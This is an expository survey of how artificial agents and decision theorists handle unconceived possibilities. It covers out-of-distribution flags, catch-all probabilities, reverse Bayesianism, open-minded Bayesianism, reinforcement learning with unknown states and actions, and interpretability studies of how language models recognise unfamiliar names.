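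An engineer could feed flags into the updating rule. A flag on an unfamiliar valve would then raise ξ for "open the valve", and the planner might choose another action. This fits the evidence reading, and unlike a classifier's flag, the resulting belief is about missing outcomes. But a single number per action cannot represent that two outcomes are missing or that a colleague knows what they are. Because ξ is assigned to actions, it also identifies the unfamiliar valve only if opening each valve counts as a separate action.

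### Language models and unfamiliar names

When a language model writes "there may be something I have not thought of", the sentence is weak evidence that the model believes it, because models also learn from their training text when people usually write such things. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared models trained on Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. The Classical Chinese models hedged more on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones, the English models hedged equally on both, and the Japanese models hardly hedged. Yet six of the eight models internally distinguished real from invented history.

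Researchers have therefore looked for signals inside the models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to look for features active on only one group. One feature was active on unknown names of all four types, including the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

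Ferrando and colleagues also changed the strength of these features, which is the kind of intervention the planning test requires. When they turned up the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could be made to refuse a question about a famous player. When they turned up the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. They had found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, so the later training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. They caution that the signal may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply any wider self-knowledge.

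*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the circuits behind such refusals. They found "known answer" features that produce false answers when they misfire. The model they studied refused by default, and recognizing a name suppressed the refusal. A name can be familiar enough to do this even when the model lacks the fact in question.

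In other models, the signal exists but has almost no effect. Brzezinka tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented athletes. A simple classifier that read the models' activity separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models gave 2,520 answers, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented athletes. Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals, and one was a hedge. Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy. All four models recognised the names of the 42 famous athletes, but the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of them and the largest about 19.

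*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested whether Pythia models would respond to made-up names with general answers, a subtler response than refusal. A person who does not know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born, for example, might still truthfully name a country or say "in his home town". The Pythia models had learned only from a large text collection. In those with more than 2 billion parameters, the internal activity separated real names from made-up ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The models still preferred specific answers for both, even when a correct general answer was available.

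Whether the signal affects behaviour therefore varies with the model and its training. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found the same difference among a panel of models asked about people. Some often declined to answer, while others always produced a confident biography.

The strongest evidence that a model can act on its own confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The study gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of activity associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and adding one associated with low confidence made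 it abstain more.

This passes the planning test but provides little evidence about unawareness. The correct answer was always among the four options, so the model was in the same position as the classifier with the blurred pet. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer on the list, which gave the model the idea that something could be missing.

The experiments with unknown names have a similar limit. A model asked when Wilson Brown was born already has the concepts of a basketball player and a date of birth, and the question supplies the name. It lacks information about this person. A refusal comes close to the pointer reading because it concerns a particular name, but the model can conceive of the kind of thing involved.

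*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to reach the harder cases with questions that combine two fields in ways absent from the training data. It tunes models to produce structured statements of their ignorance and scores these partly on how specific their concepts are. Specific statements are more useful for looking up the answer. But a model that can name the missing concept is no longer unaware of it, so the statements that score best on this measure may express ordinary uncertainty. A better test for unawareness would leave a concept out of training, check that the model responds to the gap without naming it, and see whether it asks for help only from sources likely to have the concept.

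### Why a flag supports belief but not knowledge

Suppose a system does think that a flagged photograph shows an unlisted kind. If the photograph shows a cat under a heat lamp, the thought is false, so it cannot be knowledge. Even if the photograph shows an airplane, the flag alone does not give the system knowledge in the strict sense these logics use, because the system still considers some worlds possible in which the same flag is a false alarm. A better detector makes false alarms less likely but does not rule them out.

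Rathke notes that belief does not have to be true, so his theorem about knowing everything does not rule out an agent believing that it is unaware of something. Board and Chung say that the "knowledge" in their basic logic is really belief, because it need not be true unless they add a further axiom. Without that axiom, an agent can believe that it is unaware of something it is aware of. A false flag can lead a system to make this mistake by concluding that it lacks the right label for a photograph of a cat.

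How much belief a flag supports depends on where the system is working. At the shelter, a probability of 12% justifies a closer look at the photograph but not the belief that it shows an unlisted kind. Suppose the camera moved to an airfield where half the photographs showed airplanes and the rest showed the same mix of cats and dogs. The same detector would flag 95% of the airplanes and about 7% of the rest, so about 93% of its flags would be right. The system could then reasonably believe that a flagged photograph shows an unlisted kind, but it would need something more to know this, such as a report from a staff member who had looked at the photograph.

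## How should a flag change beliefs and choices when no new possibility is named?

A system that suspects a photograph shows something unlisted still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the shelter's program can act, by filing the photograph itself, or defer to a member of staff. Acting pays 1 if the photograph shows a listed animal and u if it shows anything else. Deferring takes up staff time and pays 0.5 either way. If the probability of an unlisted case is p, acting has an expected payoff of (1 − p) + p × u, which is more than 0.5 only when

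u > 1 − 0.5 / p.

When p is 1%, the program should act if u exceeds −49. If a flag raises p to about 16%, as in the earlier example, the program should act only if u exceeds about −2.1. If filing an airplane as a cat has a payoff of −10, the flag changes the right choice from acting to deferring. At a payoff of −1, the program should act with or without the flag, and at −100 it should defer with or without it.

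The detector does not supply u or the prior probability of an unlisted case. The table shows how much the prior matters for a detector that flags 95% of unlisted inputs and 5% of familiar ones.

| Prior probability of an unlisted case | Before the detector runs, act if u exceeds | Probability after a flag | After a flag, act if u exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −499 | 2% | −26 |
| 1% | −49 | 16% | −2.1 |
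| 10% | −4 | 68% | 0.26 |

### A value for "none of the above"

To choose u, someone has to put a value on things they cannot describe. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) show how an observer could infer such a value from a person's choices. They add an abstract consequence x, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known consequences. It may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

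Their example is a choice between two medicines, one in use for some time and one newly approved. Each might succeed, fail, or have a side effect that nobody has imagined. A state specifies what each medicine would do, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | Success | Failure | Success | Failure | x | x | Success | Failure | x |
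| New medicine | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure | x | x | x |

Karni and Vierø allow only bets that people can settle afterwards. A bookmaker can promise a known prize if the new medicine has an unlisted effect, because everyone can check later. The bookmaker can also promise to deliver the newly discovered consequence, whatever it turns out to be, but only in states 5 to 9, because nobody discovers anything in states 1 to 4. For the same reason, nobody can offer x for certain.

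This is one reason Karni and Vierø do not simply add a catch-all to a standard model of choice. In such a model, people would have to rank a guaranteed x against other prizes, as if they knew what x was. Standard models also start from a fixed set of states, so they cannot represent the probability of discovering a new consequence or changes in that probability.

Karni and Vierø prove that a person whose preferences satisfy seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a probability for each state, a utility for each known consequence and one further number, u*(x), for the unknown. This number is high if the person is excited about the unknown and low if the person fears it.

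Suppose a patient gives success a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. She is sure that the old medicine has no unlisted effects, which rules out states 5, 6 and 9. She gives state 1 a probability of 0.40, state 2 a probability of 0.25, state 4 a probability of 0.05, and states 3, 7 and 8 a probability of 0.10 each. The old medicine succeeds in states 1, 3 and 7, so its value is 0.60. The new medicine succeeds in states 1 and 2 and has an unlisted effect in states 7 and 8, so its value is 0.65 + 0.20 × u*(x). She prefers the new medicine only if u*(x) exceeds −0.25.

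If her u*(x) is −1, she will bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed but take the old one. Karni and Vierø argue that this pattern would show an observer that she is aware of her unawareness. Someone who considered only states 1 to 4 would have no reason to bet on one medicine and take the other.

### Different unknowns and ignorance aversion

A single u*(x) treats all unknowns alike. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) objects that a person may expect good surprises from using AI in radiology and bad ones from using it in warfare. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated might have in mind both a good and a bad unlisted side effect, which turns the nine states into 16. An outsider can verify that something unlisted happened, but not whether the person had expected it to be good or bad. If the outsider's model allows only one kind of unknown, a rational person's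 choices can look irrational. Vierø therefore lets the value of the unknown vary with the action. The shelter's program would also need this, because deleting a photograph of something unlisted may do more harm than misfiling it.

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) drops the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. The paper uses "conscious unawareness" to mean awareness of unawareness. It describes an oil trader who can think of only two relevant contingencies, peace or war in the Middle East. Under either one, she thinks the price of oil could end up almost anywhere in a wide range, and she cannot say what would determine it. She does understand roulette, where the pocket the ball lands in settles every bet.

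The trader can win $1,000 if an investment in oil does well, or $1,000 if the ball lands in one of 13 of the wheel's 37 pockets. She prefers the roulette bet. She can also bet that the oil investment will not do well, or that the ball will land in one of the other 24 pockets, and again she prefers roulette. If she were maximising expected utility, her first choice would mean that she gives oil doing well a probability below 13/37, and her second that she gives it not doing well a probability below 24/37. The two probabilities would add up to less than one, which is impossible. Walker and Dietz think her choices can still be reasonable, because she prefers bets she understands.

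In their model, the agent has a probability π(s) for each contingency s, as well as probabilities for the payoffs that an action might have under s. The value of an action is

Σₛ π(s) × v(φ⁻¹(average of φ(payoff) under s)),

where v expresses the agent's attitude to ordinary risk and φ its attitude to payoffs whose causes it cannot describe. The inner part finds the sure payoff that the agent considers as good as the spread of payoffs under s. If the graph of φ curves downwards, this sure payoff is lower than the average, and Walker and Dietz call the agent ignorance averse.

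Suppose a flag has raised the probability of an unlisted case to 16%, u is −2, and the agent is neutral towards ordinary risk. Acting pays 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × (−2) = 0.52 on average, slightly more than deferring. If φ(x) = √(x + 3), the two payoffs have φ-values of 2 and 1, which average 1.84. The equivalent sure payoff is 1.84² − 3 = 0.39, so the agent defers. If it had known what might cause the loss, it would have valued the same gamble at 0.52 and acted.

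An engineer could make the program equally cautious here by lowering u to −3 and still have it maximize expected utility. The two designs would differ only on choices like the trader's. Ignorance aversion also doesn't remove the need to estimate payoffs. Walker and Dietz assume that the agent knows the range of possible payoffs, which is easier to know for money than for the side effects of a medicine.

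### What a discovery does to the catch-all

Now suppose the new medicine turns out to cause vivid dreams, which nobody had imagined. With vivid dreams added to success and failure on the list, there are now 4 × 4 = 16 states. States 1 to 4 stay the same, but the others split. State 7, for example, becomes one state in which the new medicine causes vivid dreams and another in which it does something still unknown.

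Karni and Vierø derive two rules for the new probabilities. States 1 to 4 keep their probabilities in the same ratios, and so do the groups of states that come from states 5 to 9. Neither rule determines how much probability the person now gives to further discoveries, which Karni and Vierø call her sense of ignorance. For the patient with the probabilities above, all three of these responses obey the rules:

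| | States 1 to 4 | States that can now be fully described | States with something still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| Sense of ignorance shrinks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sense of ignorance stays the same | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sense of ignorance grows | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Exploring the Earth reduced people's sense of ignorance because it left fewer regions to find. Discovering the structure of DNA answered old questions but also made biologists realise how much they did not know. A flag can increase the sense of ignorance even when nothing has been discovered.

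Discoveries can have effects that these rules leave out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out states a person had thought possible. Karni and Vierø also assume that a discovery does not change a person's attitude to known risks, and they cite experiments with conflicting results. Ma and Schipper could not reject the assumption. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that risk preferences changed, though Ma and Schipper suspect that the subjects in that experiment still feared further surprises.

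A person who expects a long series of discoveries also has trouble planning. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) considers two actions with one known consequence. There are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three, because each discovery creates new branches. A standard tree that started with 4 branches would have 16 and then 64. No plan written at the start is certain to remain the best one, since it cannot mention consequences that nobody has discovered. Vierø therefore requires agents to be consistent only when they look forward. After a discovery, an agent may abandon its plan and still maintain that the plan was right given what it was aware of at the time. (*Open-minded updatelessness* raises a similar problem for agents that commit to a plan early.)

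Vierø also assumes that surprises do not make agents more fearful or more excited about the unknown, and admits that this is perhaps the most controversial of the axioms. Under it, an agent whose last five surprises were all disasters expects the next one to be no worse than it would have expected before them. Vierø defends this by saying that the agent knows nothing about how good or bad unknown consequences tend to be, but that defence is weaker for a shelter that records its surprises.

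### Reverse Bayesianism and its critics

The rule that old possibilities keep their probability ratios is called reverse Bayesianism. If c is an agent's probability function before awareness growth and c′ is the one after it, the rule says that

c(X) / c(Y) = c′(X) / c′(Y)

for old propositions X and Y. The tenant gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a higher, equal and lower rent. If the tenant now gives a probability of 0.2 to the landlord selling, the rule reduces the other three to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. If the tenant later learns that the landlord will not sell, conditioning restores the original numbers, which explains the word "reverse".

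*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) retells Anna Mahtani's counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. You are staying with your friend Bob and hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability one half to the singer being Bob and one half to the landlord. Bob is a tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has probability one half. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. That can't be right, because you have only just thought of this person and have no evidence against them.

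Pettigrew also gives a counterexample to a narrower version of the rule, which applies only to the most specific possibilities on the old list and so leaves out "a tenant is singing". Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. Since you know nothing about how common any of these views are, you might reasonably give each of the four views a probability of one quarter. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although the two were equally probable before.

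In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson also deny that rationality generally requires reverse Bayesianism. In an abstract for a seminar at Stockholm University, Stefánsson says the arguments for it are not compelling and proposes a more restricted principle. A medical case shows why a restriction might help. Suppose a physician thinks an allergy is four times as likely as an infection, because no infection she can think of causes this kind of rash. Then she remembers a virus that does. "Infection" was already on her list, but it now explains the rash much better, so she should not keep the ratio at four to one.

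Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two steps. The agent first works out how its set of possibilities has changed, then extends its probabilities to the new set. On this view, a rule such as reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second step and cannot be stated properly without a theory of the first.

Pettigrew also asks whether the usual arguments for conditioning can provide a replacement. He adapts six of them, in pairs of one argument about practical payoffs and one about the accuracy of beliefs.

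| Argument for conditioning | What it requires when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| By the agent's prior, a plan to condition has the highest expected value. | Nothing |
| Any other plan leads to a certain loss or to needlessly inaccurate beliefs. | The prior must be an average of the beliefs the agent plans to adopt. |
| After learning something, the prior itself recommends the conditioned beliefs. | Keep the old probabilities if old possibilities have only split. If a wholly new one appears, nothing. |

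The first pair fails because an agent cannot calculate the value of a plan for awareness growth without listing the ways its awareness might grow, and listing them would already make it aware of them. The second pair requires very little. An agent that gives a proposition a probability of 0.5 may plan to raise that probability to 0.9 after one discovery if it plans to lower it to 0.1 after another.

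The third pair is stricter, but Pettigrew thinks it applies only while the agent still trusts its prior. Discovering a new possibility can weaken that trust, typically when the agent realises it would have started with different probabilities had it known of the possibility from the start. The loss of trust is usually local, so learning of a new political category may change your mind about Jan's politics but not about what you had for breakfast.

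### A flag that names nothing

If a system already has a catch-all, a flag is ordinary evidence for the catch-all, not awareness growth, so reverse Bayesianism doesn't apply. Suppose 10,000 photographs consist of 6,000 of cats, 3,900 of dogs and 100 of unlisted things, and the detector flags 3% of the cats, 8% of the dogs and 95% of the rest.

| | Probability before the flag | Number flagged | Probability after the flag |
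|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% | 180 | 31% |
| Dog | 39% | 312 | 53% |
| Unlisted | 1% | 95 | 16% |

Cats were more probable than dogs before the flag but less probable after it. If the system had moved probability to the catch-all and kept the old ratio between the probabilities of cats and dogs, it would have ignored part of the evidence. That ratio should stay the same only if the detector flags cats and dogs at the same rate.

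The engineers know in advance that the detector will either raise a flag or not, so they can work out the best response to each. The objection to planning for awareness growth therefore does not apply here either, and the arguments for conditioning apply in full as long as the agent still trusts its prior.

Schipper (2025) models agents that have several priors and a degree of confidence in each. When an agent becomes aware of something new, it updates both the priors and its confidence in them, then adopts the prior in which it now has the most confidence. An engineer could do something similar with flags. Suppose a system assigns 90% probability to its camera being at the shelter, where 6% of photographs get a flag, and 10% to its being at an airfield, where 50% do. After one flag the two are almost equally likely (0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 against 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05), and after a second the airfield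 is about eight times as likely.

A system without a catch-all cannot learn from a flag that something is missing. Pettigrew gives a reason to add a catch-all. An agent that divides all its probability over an incomplete list will accept bets on which it can lose but never gain. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the photograph shows a cat, and 40 cents for one that returns $1 if it shows a dog. If it buys both, it breaks even when the photograph shows either animal and loses $1 when the photograph shows an airplane.

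Adding the catch-all is a small case of awareness growth, since the system gains the proposition "none of these". Under reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" shrink by the same factor, but the rule doesn't specify that factor. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) notes that the rule generally does not determine all the new probabilities, and proposes an extra assumption to narrow them down. If a flag prompts the engineers to add the catch-all, they also have to avoid counting the flag twice, once when they choose the catch-all's probability and again as evidence for the catch-all.

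Mahtani's objection applies to catch-alls too. Suppose the system also had the proposition "the photograph shows an animal", which was certain when cats and dogs were the only possibilities. "None of these" covers both a fox, which would make the proposition true, and an airplane, which would make it false. The ratio between the probabilities of "animal" and "cat" should therefore change by an amount that depends on what is missing, which the system doesn't know.

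Some philosophers regard catch-alls as defective propositions for reasons like this. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle awareness growth. On this view, becoming aware of a new possibility refines what the agent already had. The airplane would be a part of "none of these" that the system can now tell apart from the rest.

### Open-minded Bayesians and the truth

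Statisticians have a related problem when someone proposes a new theory after some of the data have come in. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested keeping a catch-all for theories that nobody has proposed yet. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this into open-minded Bayesianism, and Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) examine its main versions in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*.

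The vocal version gives the catch-all a prior t and a likelihood L(data), which is the probability of the data if none of the listed hypotheses is true. Neither has a numerical value. After seeing the data, the probability of a listed hypothesis H is

P(H) × H(data) / [Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × Hⱼ(data) + t × L(data)],

where H(data) is the probability of the data under H. The unknown L(data) is like p(x | OOD), the density of an image among unfamiliar inputs, which a detector cannot learn from familiar data.

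The silent version avoids these unknown terms by assuming at each stage that the current list is complete. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it any probability q and multiplies all the others by 1 − q, which preserves their ratios. The hybrid version works the same way between proposals, but the prior of each new hypothesis must come from the probability reserved for the catch-all.

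None of these versions specifies how much an agent should raise the probability of the catch-all when a flag names no new possibility. The vocal agent cannot work out a number, and the other two leave the catch-all out of their calculations until someone proposes a new hypothesis.

A standard Bayesian agent whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will, with probability one, come to predict as well as the true hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the same holds for open-minded agents if people eventually stop proposing new hypotheses. If people never stop, all three versions of the open-minded agent can fail to predict that well, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

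Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a silent agent already has this hypothesis on its list. Someone keeps proposing new hypotheses on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives each one a probability of 0.2. Each time, the agent's probability of tails is at least 0.2, although the true probability is 0.1, so its predictions never converge to the true probability.

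The problem remains if the agent must choose a prior for each new hypothesis and then condition on the old data, because people can design a hypothesis to fit those data perfectly. After only ten tosses, such a hypothesis can rise from a prior of just over 1/200 to a probability above 10%. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's own forward-looking version, the prior of a new hypothesis comes out of a limited reserve, and the agent treats the old data as if the new hypothesis had predicted them as well as the agent did. A new hypothesis can then gain probability only from later data. They prove that this version converges on the truth.

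The shelter could have the same problem if its program created a new class for every flagged photograph. Its 10,000 photographs produce about 500 false flags, and each would add a class for something that does not exist. If every new class got a large share of the probability, the program's predictions about ordinary cats and dogs might never become accurate. A bare flag should therefore raise the probability of the catch-all, and the program should add a class only when someone identifies the object or similar photographs keep arriving.

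### Learning from past surprises

The missing prior could come from past surprises, as in Grant and Quiggin's argument about games in which players are aware of only part of the game. As Vierø describes their work, players can find by induction that particular actions tend to lead to surprises. The shelter could similarly use its records to estimate how often a flag leads to one. If staff have checked 500 flagged photographs and 80 showed something unlisted, the program can use 16% as the probability that the next flagged photograph will too, provided that the camera stays where it is.

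Grant and Quiggin (2015) value surprises very differently than Karni and Vierø do. According to Karni and Vierø's summary, a surprise in this model is either better or worse than every known consequence, and agents do not estimate how likely surprises are. Agents rank any act that might lead to a bad surprise below every surprise-free act. If filing a photograph might lead to a bad surprise and deferring cannot, the program should defer at 1%, as it does at 16%. A flag could then change the decision only by revealing that an act the program had thought safe might lead to a surprise. This rule would make the program defer on almost everything, since few acts are certain to avoid bad surprises.

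The shelter can also use its records to estimate u, but this estimate is less reliable than the one for the probability. Suppose the program had filed all 80 unlisted photographs itself, with an average payoff of −0.5. This is well above the threshold of −2.1, so the program should keep filing flagged photographs. But if one of the 80 had led to a payoff of −200, the average would have been about −3, and the program should defer. A loss that happens on average once in 80 surprises has a better than one in three chance of not appearing in the first 80.

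## How have learning agents been built to handle what they had not conceived of?

The shelter's program has a fixed list of classes, and people decide when to add to it. Researchers have built agents that add to their own lists of states, actions or causes as they learn. In some designs, the agent can identify the missing item from the surprising event alone. In others, the event shows only that something is missing, as a detector's flag might, and the agent then has to find out what.

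### New states with an average value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Its current situation is its state, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed a learner that starts without a complete list of states. It acts in T episodes of H steps each, and every episode begins in the same familiar state.

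The agent's aware domain is the set of states for which it has value estimates. Its unaware domain is the set of states whose existence and value it does not know. When the agent reaches an unaware state, that state permanently joins the aware domain. Zhu and colleagues compare the agent to a spacecraft that has explored its home planet and then leaves it. The set of actions is fixed, so the agent can always act in a new state.

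A new state starts with the average estimated value of the known states. If a robot knows three rooms with estimated values of 8, 6 and 4, a room it had not conceived of starts at 6. In the new room, the robot first takes the action with the highest average estimate across the known rooms, such as "drive forward".

The proofs rely on an assumption that Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition. Write V*(s) for the value of state s under the best possible policy. With high probability, every unknown state must satisfy

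V*(s) ≤ average of V* over the known states,

and a similar inequality must hold for each action. The algorithm needs this because it works by optimism. It keeps an upper limit on the value of each state and acts as if the limits were true. An agent that overrates an option will try it and find out, but one that underrates an option may never try it. Under the homeland condition, the average of the known limits is also a valid limit for a new state. Zhu and colleagues show that a smaller multiple of the average might not be.

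They measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start:

regret = Σₜ [V*(s₁) − Vₜ(s₁)],

where s₁ is the starting state and Vₜ is the value of the policy in episode t. The table gives upper bounds on regret for S states and A actions, without constants and logarithms.

| | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm, all states known | √(H³SAT) + H⁴SA |
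| Adapted algorithm, some states unknown | √(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T |

Both bounds grow in proportion to √T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The extra term can still be large, since it is √(HS/A) times the first term. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, it is about 16 times as large. The two bounds match only when there are at least H × S actions, which is 1,000 in this example. Upper bounds can be loose, though, so unknown states may add less loss than this.

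### Traps and the homeland condition

The homeland condition limits how good a new state can be, but not how bad. Suppose the robot with the three rooms discovers a cellar. In one version the cellar is a trap worth 0, and in another it holds a treasure and is worth 10.

| | True value | Starting value | Known alternative | Homeland condition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0 | 6 | 4 | Holds | The robot goes back |
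| Treasure | 10 | 6 | 8 | Fails | The robot may never go back |

Suppose the trap allows five actions, all worthless, and the robot can try only one per visit. It rates the cellar by its best action, so the rating stays at 6 until it has tried all five. That takes five visits, each of which costs it the 4 it could have earned elsewhere, for a total loss of 20. Over 10,000 episodes this is negligible. (The full algorithm also adds a bonus for untried actions, which would make the cellar look even better.)

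But if the cellar destroys the robot on the first visit, there is no second episode, and the robot loses at least 4 for each of the 10,000 episodes, or 40,000 in all. The homeland condition holds here too, because the cellar is still worth less than the average room. The loss stays small in the first case because the robot returns to the starting state after every episode.

The proofs also assume that any action in any state has at least a small chance of leading to every other state. With 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a 5% allowance for failure, this minimum chance has to be about 0.41%. If there are 100 states, at least 41% of the probability of where the agent goes next is then spread evenly over all of them, whatever the agent does. This helps the agent discover every state early, but few real environments work this way.

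### Searching for missing actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) had already modelled agents that are unaware of some states and actions when Zhu and colleagues called their scenario "completely untouched" in reinforcement learning. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) Halpern and colleagues thought missing states caused no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can use standard methods if it knows the actions available there. Missing actions are harder, since an agent can't perform an action it isn't aware of.

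Their agent knows that it may lack some actions, and it has an action called "explore" for finding them. Each attempt succeeds with probability D(j, t), where j is the number of undiscovered actions and t is the number of attempts made in that state, including the current one. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as the unsearched area shrinks. A mathematician looking for a proof may think success less likely after each failure, because there may be no proof.

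Halpern and colleagues show that an agent can fail even if it knows almost everything. Suppose it has one action, which pays 1 each time, and knows that exactly one other exists and pays 3. On attempt t, it finds the other action with probability 1/(t + 1)². The probability that it has found nothing after t attempts is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

This is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the better action however long it explores. No algorithm can guarantee it an expected reward above 2. The agent is aware of its unawareness and knows what the missing action is worth, but it has no reliable way to find it.

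No algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play if the discovery probabilities D(1, t) are all below one and have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX can learn to play near-optimally without knowing how many actions exist. It explores each state until the probabilities add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With N = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sum has to reach ln 800, or about 6.7.

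| Probability of discovery on attempt t | Attempts needed in each state |
|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 669 |
| 1/(t + 1) | About 1,220 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | No number is enough |

### Asking an expert what is missing

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farming agent that can consult an expert, because a farmer who has never heard of fungus is unlikely to discover fungicide by planting more barley. The agent starts out knowing only a few variables, such as soil type and rainfall, and builds a causal model of how these and its own actions affect the harvest. The expert knows every relevant variable, always tells the truth and introduces at most one new term per message.

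The agent can work out that a variable is missing before anyone names it:

1. The expert says that, in the current circumstances, it would have been better to use fertiliser.
2. In a later season with the same soil and rainfall, the expert says it would have been better not to use it.
3. The expert is truthful, so the two seasons must have differed in some way that the agent has no variable for.
4. The agent asks what was different.
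5. The expert replies that the temperature was high, and the agent adds temperature to its model.

At the third step, the agent infers that it is unaware of some variable, but it cannot tell which. This is very close to the physician's state of mind when she refers her patient. The agent can make a similar inference from its rewards. If two harvests were alike in every respect it knows about but brought different rewards, it asks what else matters, and may learn that bad publicity does.

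These inferences are more reliable than a detector's flag, because a contradiction proves that something is missing. The proof holds only if the rewards contain no random noise and the expert never errs. If the expert can err, a contradiction might be only a mistake.

Innes and colleagues chose not to let the agent add an unnamed variable after the third step. If it did, it would later have to work out whether that placeholder was temperature or something else. They also assumed that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it is told the variable's name, so it doesn't have to learn what the name refers to.

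They tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems with 21 two-valued variables each, which gives about 2 million possible states. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. Each run had 3,000 steps, and in each step the agent either took an action or received a message. The table shows how much less reward per decision the agent's final policy earns, on average, than the best policy, for the problems where the agent did best and worst.

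| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with 2 variables and never adds any | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Starts with 2 variables and adds others | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Adds variables, but keeps less of what it has learned | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Starts with all 21 variables | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Adding variables greatly improved the final policy but hardly changed the total reward during learning. On the best problem, the agent that added variables earned 70,043, less than 1% more than the 69,541 earned by the agent that never did. Too much advice lowered the total reward, because the agent could not act while receiving it. With an expert who interrupted more readily, the total fell to 48,726.

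*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the method to tasks with many steps. When the agent discovers a variable, it gives 90% of its probability to its old causal models, in the same ratios as before, and 10% to versions that include the new variable. This update resembles reverse Bayesianism. The agent learned faster than one that started over after each discovery. In a simulated factory with 14 variables and 14 actions, it converged on the best policy even though it began knowing of only one variable and four actions, as if its only goal were to connect two parts.

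Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. The agent may therefore remain unaware of things that make little difference. In another test, a robot had to fetch coffee and could get wet in the rain. A tolerant expert never told it that it could pick up an umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without one.

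### Experiments with unannounced changes

In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA launched SAIL-ON, a programme to build agents that can cope with novelty. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme dealt with events that violate an agent's assumptions about the world and sorted them into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

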